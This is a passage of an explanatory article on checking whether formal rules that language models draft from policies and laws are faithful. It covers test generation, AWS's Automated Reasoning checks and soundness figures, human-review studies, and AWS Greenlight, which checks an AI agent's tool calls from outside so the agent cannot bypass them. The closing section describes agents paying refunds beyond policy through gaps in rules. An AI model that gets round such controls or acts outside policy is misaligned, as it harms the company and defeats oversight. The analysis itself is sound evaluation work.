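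A reviewer who sees only scenarios that the rules allow can't tell that a rule is too strict. If the hospital exception is missing, the policy also allows every refund that the formal rule allows, so the reviewer has no reason to reject any of them. To reveal this fault, the solver has to generate refunds that the rule *forbids*, such as an unapproved $800 refund to a hospital. AWS recommends adding tests that consist of a question, an answer and the expected verdict, and these can include such cases.

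### Reaching every branch

Tax and benefit rules have too many exceptions for anyone to think of a case for each combination. *Concolic testing* (from "concrete" and "symbolic") tries to choose cases that run every branch of a program. A tool runs the program on one case and records the conditions that determined its path. It then reverses one of those conditions and uses a solver to find a case that meets the changed set, so that the next run takes a different branch. The tool repeats this until it has tried every branch or runs out of time.

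*CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) applies the method to Catala, the programming language for statutes. Its example is an invented 20% income tax with two exceptions. Households earning up to $10,000 pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. Suppose the tool starts with a household that earns $50,000 and has no children, which pays 20%. Reversing the condition on children produces a household with three, which pays 15%. Reversing the condition on income produces a low-income household without children, which pays 10%. In the remaining combination, a low-income household with three children, the program stops with an error because both exceptions apply and the law gives neither priority.

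The Catala version of France's housing benefits has 19,655 lines, including the legal text. The test-generation tool produced 186,390 tests for it in under seven hours of computing time. The tool doesn't need the correct results to find crashes, conflicting exceptions and situations that no rule covers. To find a branch that computes the wrong amount, however, someone has to compare the result with the law. At one minute per test, checking them all would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work, so reviewers would have to choose a sample.

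The method also covers only the branches that the program has. If a model leaves out the hospital exception, the program has no hospital branch for the tool to test. When models translated tax forms into Lean, the branches existed, but the human-written returns used for repair reached only 44% of them. Concolic testing could supply cases for the rest, but accountants would still have to work out the correct tax for each.

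### Testing without knowing the right answer

The correct tax for a particular person is often hard to establish. *Metamorphic testing* avoids the need for it by changing a case in a way whose effect is known and checking that the program's output changes accordingly. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) applied this method to tax programs, using relations between cases worked out with tax experts. For example, US law gives blind taxpayers a larger deduction, so if two taxpayers differ only in that one is blind, the blind taxpayer should not owe more, whatever the exact amounts are.

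Tests that make only simple comparisons miss some serious errors. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that should tax income up to $11,600 at 10% and the next part at 12%, but taxes everything at 12%. On an income of $20,000, it charges $2,400 instead of $2,168. The program still passes the test that a higher income never means a lower tax, because the tax it charges rises with income.

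Their method therefore compares rates of change. In one test, the tax rate for a single person rises from 12% to 22% at $40,525. Tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar between incomes of $35,000 and $40,525, and by an average of almost 18 cents between $35,000 and $48,000, because part of that range falls in the higher bracket. A program with a flat rate gives the same figure for both ranges and fails. But the test requires only that the average be higher over the wider range, so a program that wrongly started the 22% bracket at $45,000 would pass with an average of about 14 cents.

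Three relations are enough to expose the faulty refund rules:

- Adding a manager's approval should never turn an allowed refund into a forbidden one. The reversed rule fails, because it blocks a $200 refund once a manager approves it.
- For an unapproved $800 refund, changing the customer from a private person to a hospital should change the verdict. The rule with the dropped exception fails.
- For the same refund, changing the customer from a private person to a bookshop should not change the verdict. The rule with the widened exception fails.

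Whoever writes these relations has to know that the exception covers only hospitals. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues leave that work to a language model, which reads the tax rules and proposes the test values. They checked only a sample by hand during development. If the model gets an exception wrong, it could write a relation that its own faulty program satisfies.

### Does the specification reject faulty programs?

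*Mutation testing* measures how weak a specification is by making small changes to a correct program and counting how many of the altered programs the specification rejects. *P³* (2026) defines the mutation rejection rate as the share rejected among altered programs that behave differently from the original. The specification must also accept the original program's results, because otherwise a specification that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

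In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) used the method on assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point while a program runs. They had models add assertions to correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from 2024, scored 0.899 out of 1 for valid syntax and 0.631 for correctness (the assertions hold when the correct program runs), but only 0.260 for completeness (the assertions reject altered programs that reach the same point).

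For example, an assertion that a list has a length of at least zero is correct but useless, because it is true of every list. An assertion that a list of time intervals contains no overlaps is too strong if placed before the step that merges them, because the correct program would fail it. The low correctness and completeness scores can't be read as error rates for policies, since the models were describing the inner workings of code rather than translating a text.

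People write weak specifications too. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) made 40 kinds of change to 794 real Dafny programs. They examined some of the altered programs that still passed verification and found five weak specifications, an average of one per 241 lines of code.

Mutation testing can also raise false alarms when a rule permits more than one result. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out that changing one valid output can produce another valid output. If a policy allows refunds by card or as store credit, a specification that accepts both is correct, but a test that treats a change from one to the other as a fault would mark the specification as too weak.

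The larger problem for regulations is that the method needs a correct program to start from. If a model misreads the refund policy and writes both a program and a formal rule that exempt all businesses, every altered version of the program starts from that mistake. The formal rule may reject all of them and get a perfect score. It would also reject the correct program, but the test can't show this because nobody has that program to check.

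### Who decides what the right answer is?

Test cases are reliable only if their expected verdicts are correct. The $501 refund to a bookshop exposes the widened exception because the policy forbids that refund. But if the test is written by a model with the same misreading, that "hospital" means any business, the expected verdict will be "allowed" and the faulty rule will pass.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often tests written by models miss faults in code written by models. They had five models write programs for three collections of Python tasks. From the faulty programs that passed at least half of the existing tests, they chose the one for each task whose fault was hardest to find. The same models then wrote new tests. The researchers counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed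 on a correct one.

Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program. All five models did worse in the shared conversation, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Telling the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more tests when checking its own code than when working from the description alone (7,789 versus 4,374), but it detected fewer faults. The amount of code that ran didn't explain the difference, since the tests usually ran more than 95% of the lines in both conditions. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written by models that had seen the code, but they were more likely to expect the right result. This suggests that the models that had seen the code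 tended to accept its mistakes as correct, although the researchers didn't examine the expected results directly.

Even without access to the code, the models missed about three quarters of the faults. Some tests never reached the faulty behaviour, and in others the model may have misunderstood the task the same way twice. The faults were also deliberately hard, so the models would catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* also finds that a description of the intended behaviour helps models write better tests, but still concludes that people have to check the expected results.

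*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* notes that a test with wrong expectations passes on the faulty code and runs its lines, so developers who judge tests by passes and coverage will rate it highly. Some systems discard every test that the current program fails, but *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) warns that this can remove the tests that reveal a defect.

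Policy checkers face the same risk. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes a service that can generate test questions and answers from the document it used to write the rules. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyGeneratedTestCase* specifies that each generated test comes with an expected verdict. These tests can still catch slips, such as a $5,000 limit in the formal rule where the test correctly uses $500. But if the model misinterprets a sentence every time, only an answer written by someone else will reveal the mistake.

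The expected verdict for a test case can come from people who have never seen the formal rule. Goutagny and colleagues note that some public administrations have departments that write test cases by hand and work out the results from the law. A company could ask the manager responsible for refunds to decide 50 cases, including boundary cases that a solver generates. Past decisions take less work to collect, but they help only if people made them correctly. If the chatbot made them, they contain its errors. Human answers can be wrong too. The hand-written airline rules, for example, blocked permitted cabin changes. A failed test is therefore a reason to check both the rule and the expected verdict.

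### Which method finds which fault?

In the table, "yes" means the method exposes the fault if the user chooses suitable cases and makes no mistakes. "Partly" means it works only in some situations, and "no" means it finds the fault only by luck. The row for independent answers has "yes" throughout, but a large rulebook has far more possible cases than anyone can answer by hand.

| Method | Rules conflict | Rule always true | Rule missing | Exception dropped | Exception widened | Implication reversed | Wrong limit |
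|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver and name checks on the rules alone | yes | yes | no | partly | partly | no | partly |
| Coverage: does each requirement have a rule? | no | no | yes | partly | no | no | no |
| Faithfulness: does the text justify each rule? | partly | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Round-trip check | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Comparison of two models' rules | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
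| Test cases, answers from people who know the policy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Test cases, answers from the same model | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Concolic testing without expected answers | yes | no | partly | no | no | no | no |
| Metamorphic testing | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Mutation testing, program by the same model | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
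| Human inspection of the rules | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |

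## How well does a working policy checker do, with and without human review?

Amazon's commercial service, Automated Reasoning checks, combines several of these methods to test a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Bayless and colleagues, who built it, published their first results in November 2025. A later version of the paper, with An as first author, repeats the main test with more questions and newer comparison models.

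### Two stages

In the first stage, which happens once per policy, a language model turns the document into formal rules. The company can then have people review them. Reviewers can use the solver's warnings and test questions, and they can read the rules themselves, either in SMT-LIB or in English that a program generates from fixed templates. A reviewer who finds a faulty rule can describe the problem in plain language. A model then rewrites the rule, which could introduce a new fault.

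The second stage runs every time the chatbot answers. Three models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares the translations. Suppose two models translate an answer about an $800 refund as "needs approval" and the third translates it as "doesn't need approval". The first translation gets a confidence score of 2/3 and the second gets 1/3. By default, the system continues only if the score is 3/3. Otherwise it reports the translation as ambiguous and shows a case on which two translations differ.

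If all three agree, the solver checks the claim against the policy's rules. An and colleagues count an answer as approved only if the finding is Valid, meaning the answer follows from the rules.

### The cheaper ticket

The park fee example shows what the solver adds. In it, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to enter in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but only 25% if they use credits, and any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Credits cost 60 cents each, come in batches of five, and are worth a dollar each for up to half of the fee.

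| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Cash for the rest | $32.50 | $23.13 |
| Total with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both interpreted the rules correctly, but they dismissed credits because credits reduce the discount, and neither worked out the total. The solver found the combination that costs 41 cents less because it searches every combination the rules allow. It could do this only because the formal policy included the rule on credits.

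The solver returned Satisfiable rather than Invalid because the question doesn't state how many credits the visitor will buy. Someone at the ticket office would call the chatbot's answer wrong. Either finding prevents the answer from being approved.

### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues set themselves the target of at least 99% *soundness*, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all answers checked).

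The researchers tested the service on existing questions and human-written answers about policy documents. They created wrong answers by removing a necessary condition, negating the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The first version of the test had 349 valid answers and 173 others, and the later one had 377 and 186. The researchers checked each answer three times in the later version and, judging by the counts, apparently did the same in the first. Nobody corrected the formal rules before the test.

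For comparison, the researchers had language models judge the answers directly, without formal logic. The later version also compares against LINC, an earlier system from other researchers that translates text into logic.

| Version | Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Checker, three translations agree | 163 | 13 | 7.4% | 15.6% | 99.2% |
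| First | Checker, two of three agree | 213 | 21 | 9.0% | 20.3% | 98.7% |
| First | Checker, single translation | 332 | 22 | 6.2% | 31.7% | 98.6% |
| First | Three model judges agree | 304 | 26 | 7.9% | 29.0% | 98.3% |
| Later | Checker, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| Later | Checker, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Later | Checker, single translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
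| Later | Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Later | One model judge, extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| Later | LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% |

In its strictest setting, the first version reached 99.2% soundness but approved fewer than one in six valid answers. Of its 176 approvals, 13 were wrong. Soundness was still high because it is calculated by dividing the wrong approvals by all 1,566 decisions, most of which were refusals to approve.

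A checker that approves nothing would have 100% soundness. LINC comes close, with 99.9% soundness and only 76 approvals. It could not formalize the answer in 696 of 1,689 cases. In the later version, An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", so they also report the share of valid answers that the checker approves. Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 99.5% of a chatbot's answers are right, a checker that approves everything has 99.5% soundness.

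Much of the checker's soundness score comes from approving rarely. Randomly discarding 73% of the 671 approvals by the single judge with extended reasoning would leave about 168 right approvals and 13 wrong ones, for a soundness of 99.2%. The checker did slightly better, with 169 right and 10 wrong, but chance could easily explain a difference of three wrong approvals.

Wrong answers should make up a smaller share of approvals in practice than in the test, where a third of the answers were wrong by design. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. At the later version's rates, the strict checker would approve about 1,420 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. The single judge would approve about 5,220 right answers and 44 wrong ones, or 0.8%. The checker's approvals would be about as reliable as the judge's, but far fewer wrong answers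 would reach customers with an approval.

This projection assumes that a real chatbot's mistakes are as easy to catch as the artificial ones. An and colleagues list this as a limitation in the later version, because removing or negating a condition may not produce the kinds of errors that models make in practice.

### Why the designers prefer caution

An and colleagues designed the service for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do more harm than a delay. Their example is a chatbot that tells customers they qualify for 0% interest. If the checker doesn't approve an answer, the company can have the chatbot revise it or pass the question to an employee. They therefore take a low approval rate to mean more deferrals rather than more failures.

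They considered using precision, the share of approvals that are right, as their main measure. They chose soundness instead because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. But someone reading an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be right, and precision measures this. It was 94.4% in the later test.

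How much a checker's caution limits its usefulness depends on how well the answers it defers are handled. An and colleagues collected policies from six businesses, refined the formal rules by hand and let a model revise answers that the checker had not approved. In the later version, the share of answers found Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. Within five rounds, revision succeeded for 83% of the answers first found Invalid and 69% of those found Satisfiable, but only 25% of those with ambiguous translations, where the policy's variables often needed fixing instead.

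The checker itself graded the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many were right. Revision also gives a wrong answer more chances to be approved. The first test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer, and after up to ten rounds of revision the checker approved an answer to one of them. Under the same procedure, the panel of three model judges approved answers to nine of the 14, and the other three model-judging methods approved answers to all 14.

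### Three translations of the answer, one of the policy

The three-model comparison covers only the second stage. Three models translate each question and answer, but they all use the single formal policy that the first stage produced. Their agreement therefore gives no information about whether the policy's own rules are faithful.

Suppose the first stage has widened the exception in the refund policy from hospitals to all businesses. The chatbot tells a bookshop that its $800 refund doesn't need approval. All three models translate this answer correctly, as `amount = 800`, `business` and the conclusion `not needsApproval`, so the confidence score is 3/3, the highest possible. If the formal policy states that refunds to businesses need no approval, the conclusion follows and the service returns a finding of Valid, even though the original policy requires approval for this refund.

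The comparison catches mistakes in translating answers, but the two versions of the test gave conflicting results on whether it makes approvals more reliable. In the later version, requiring all three translations to agree reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and right ones from 317 to 169, so a smaller share of approvals was wrong. In the first version, it reduced wrong approvals from 22 to 13 but halved the right ones, so the share of wrong approvals rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. Both changes in the share of wrong approvals are small enough to be chance, but the comparison clearly makes approvals rarer.

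The published counts don't separate wrong approvals caused by errors in the formal policy from those caused by errors in translating the answer. Some may come from sentences that all three models misread, since difficult text tends to mislead several models at once.

The formal policy can also affect checkers that don't use a solver. When An and colleagues gave their panel of three judges the formal rules instead of the original document, wrong approvals fell from 26 to 18 and correct ones fell from 304 to 259. With both texts, the panel made 37 wrong approvals and 358 correct ones, more of each than with either text alone.

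### An airline's refund policy

An and colleagues tested the service on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair to find out what human review adds. They compared the unreviewed formal policy with one that people had revised over several hours.

One fault came from an exception in another part of the document. The policy first states that passengers are not entitled to a refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. Later it lists special circumstances in which they are. The model turned these passages into two rules:

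1. If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
2. If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

A passenger whom the airline turned away at the gate didn't travel, although the flight operated. The first rule denies this passenger a refund and the second grants one. When the chatbot correctly said that such a passenger could get a refund, the solver returned Impossible, because no passenger in that situation can satisfy both rules. The system also displayed the two conflicting rules. Each looks like a faithful translation of its sentence, so the fault appears only when someone reads them together. A reviewer can fix it by adding the exception to the first rule.

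Other problems were in the policy itself. It lets passengers claim a refund if the departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether those who took the flight can still claim. Another provision covers a death before the day of travel but leaves open what happens if the death is on that day. An and colleagues argue that only people with authority over the policy can settle such questions.

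The test had 62 items, drawn from sentences in the policy, from questions and answers written by a model, and from questions and answers written by three people. The researchers determined the correct findings by hand.

| Formal policy | Wrong approvals, out of 18 | Right approvals, out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Without human review | 2 | 11 (25%) |
| With human review | 0 | 20 (45.5%) |

The paper gives a false-positive rate of 8.7% without review, which would fit 2 out of 23. But by its own counts, 18 answers should not have been approved, and 2 out of 18 is 11%.

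Human review nearly doubled the number of correct approvals, although the checker still didn't approve 24 of the 44 valid answers. The evidence on wrong approvals is much weaker. A checker that wrongly approves 10% of bad answers would approve none of 18 about 15% of the time. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while revising the policy, so they may have corrected the errors that the tests measured. They held out about a third of the items, which would include only about six bad answers if the proportion was the same.

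### From one policy to 1,467 rules

The airline policy is short enough for a few people to review in an afternoon or two. An and colleagues also ran the first stage on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables. Even at two minutes per rule, one person would need about 49 hours to read them all once.

A reviewer who read each rule once would also miss faults like the one about denied boarding, which lay in the relation between two rules. The 1,467 rules form more than a million pairs, too many to compare by hand. A solver can search for conflicts automatically, but it can't detect an exception missing from both rules.

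In the first version of the paper, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that rulebooks of this size are hard for people to review. They also say that features such as tables of numbers, cross-references and implicit assumptions make a document harder to translate faithfully. Large regulations tend to have many of these features, so they need review the most, even though they are also the hardest to review.

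### Can people check formal rules by reading them?

Even a patient reviewer may miss a fault. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can judge rules written in signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually" within a time limit. The 62 adult participants judged rules for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a rule restricting the blue team's moves, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether the rule left no possible plan or allowed blue to lose.

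On average, people got 45% right. Half of the rules in the experiment were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants tended to approve the rules. They were right more often than not about valid rules, but mostly wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although a single losing plan is enough to make a rule unsafe. Someone who reviews a formal policy in the same way would think of one refund that the rule handles correctly and stop checking.

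The researchers showed people the rules as a formula, as a decision tree, and in English with each condition on its own line. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. This matters for policy checkers because Amazon's service offers non-experts similar English. Templates remove unfamiliar symbols, but the reader still has to work out what the conditions imply together.

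The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. A company therefore can't use an expert's confidence to tell which rules need a second look.

Siu and colleagues also looked for earlier evidence that people can interpret such rules. Of 25 papers that claimed or assumed this, none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

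Their task was harder than comparing a refund rule with one sentence, because participants had to imagine every plan that a rule allows and most had never seen the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) gave smaller tasks to people with more training. The tasks used linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Participants explained short formulas in English and translated English sentences into formulas.

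| Participants | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People made fewer errors reading formulas than writing them, which supports having a model write the rules and a person check them. But they were tested on single formulas, and a reviewer who misread 15% of 1,467 rules would misread about 220.

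Many of the errors came from misunderstanding *until*. In linear temporal logic, a formula stating that a refund stays on hold *until* a manager approves it is true only if the manager eventually approves. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed this requirement at least once. A reviewer with the same misconception would accept the formula for a policy that lets managers leave a refund on hold forever.

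When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". A rule without it may apply only at the first moment, so a ban on unapproved refunds would cover only the first day.

Greenman and colleagues began their study after two of them attended a talk about robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it.

Most company policies don't need temporal logic, and Amazon's service doesn't use it, but people also misread ordinary "if … then" rules. Siu and colleagues cite a study in which students in a formal specification course correctly interpreted 79% of the implications they read. None of these experiments asked people to compare a formal rule with the text it came from, so the share of translation faults that a reviewer would catch remains unknown.

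Siu and colleagues propose ways to make the task easier. Reviewers could choose the correct rule from several candidates, which makes it harder to approve a rule just because it is the only one offered. Designers could also show each rule with examples of what it allows. Training could draw on auditing, where people learn to look for ways to break a rule.

### Two exceptions lost on the way to code

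Reviewers can also look at an intermediate version of a rule before it becomes code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025) describes experiments in which researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute had GPT-4o translate rules on public benefits, including the food assistance programme SNAP.

In one experiment, the model had to write a program that decides whether someone in Georgia must register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt, and a three-step process in which the model summarised the policy, turned the summary into pseudocode (program steps written in ordinary language), and turned that into code.

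The step-by-step approach lost exceptions. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The pseudocode then exempted every caretaker, without checking whether the person cared for was a young child or incapacitated. The code repeated these errors and failed to run because the pseudocode did not define "head of household" as an input.

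Someone who knows the policy could have found both faulty exceptions in the summary and pseudocode without reading any code. But each step needs its own review, because a correct summary doesn't guarantee correct pseudocode. The detailed prompt gave the best program of the three, though its output was only partly correct. The researchers concluded that people have to review the results. They lacked test cases written by policy experts, so they relied more on their own qualitative assessment of the programs. With the short and detailed prompts, they also found it hard to tell a misreading of the policy from a programming mistake.

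In another experiment, the researchers limited the model's task by writing a template of the rules that a state's programme needs, such as income limits by household size. The model only had to fill in the values. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. When a search system supplied relevant passages from the documents, the model filled in nearly everything correctly. One of the exceptions was Georgia's certification period, which it got wrong because the document collection lacked the necessary passage.

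A filled-in template is easy to check, since a reviewer can compare each value with the manual. But the template covers only the rules its authors thought of, so people still have to do the most difficult part of the translation.

### What Greenlight does about translation faults

In December 2026, AWS introduced a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies formal rules to the actions of AI agents. The company's chief executive, Matt Garman, explained the need for it by saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The exact figure is 37%, and the same arithmetic applies to a rulebook of 1,000 rules if each rule has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

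*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service in which a language model drafts rules from materials the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of what agents have done. A solver checks for rules that conflict and for ways an agent could reach resources it isn't approved to access. Before accepting a change, the company's staff can see which scenarios and recorded actions it would block. Once they approve the rules, Greenlight checks every tool call the agent makes. It runs outside the agent, so the agent can't alter or bypass the rules.

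The solver can find a rule that contradicts another, as in the airline case. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the solver looks for gaps, including combinations of permissions that allow an unintended action. But it checks only the formal rules, so a widened hospital exception can still pass.

Frank Dickson, an industry analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), makes the same distinction, arguing that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one. Dickson also points out that many companies have unwritten exceptions, and that a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. A rule about customers recorded as "hospital" would not apply to one recorded as "Hosp.", even if the model had understood the policy.

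Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations by default, which limits the damage if the company forgets to mention a tool. This default offers less protection if the company allows a tool but the model leaves out a condition on its use. An agent with permission to pay refunds could then pay an $800 refund without a manager's approval.

Another risk is that a model drafting rules from the logs could turn an error into policy. If an agent has been paying bookshops without approval for months, its records make this look like normal practice. After deployment, Greenlight can also propose changes based on recent activity. A person has to approve each change, but the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people tend to approve rules.

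The preview of blocked actions helps most with rules that are too strict. If the model has dropped the hospital exception, a refund to a hospital appears on the list, and an employee who knows the policy can object. But if the model has widened the exception, the employee has to notice that the bookshop's refund is missing. Amazon's older service generates scenarios that show what the rules allow, so rules that are too strict are harder to notice there than rules that are too loose.
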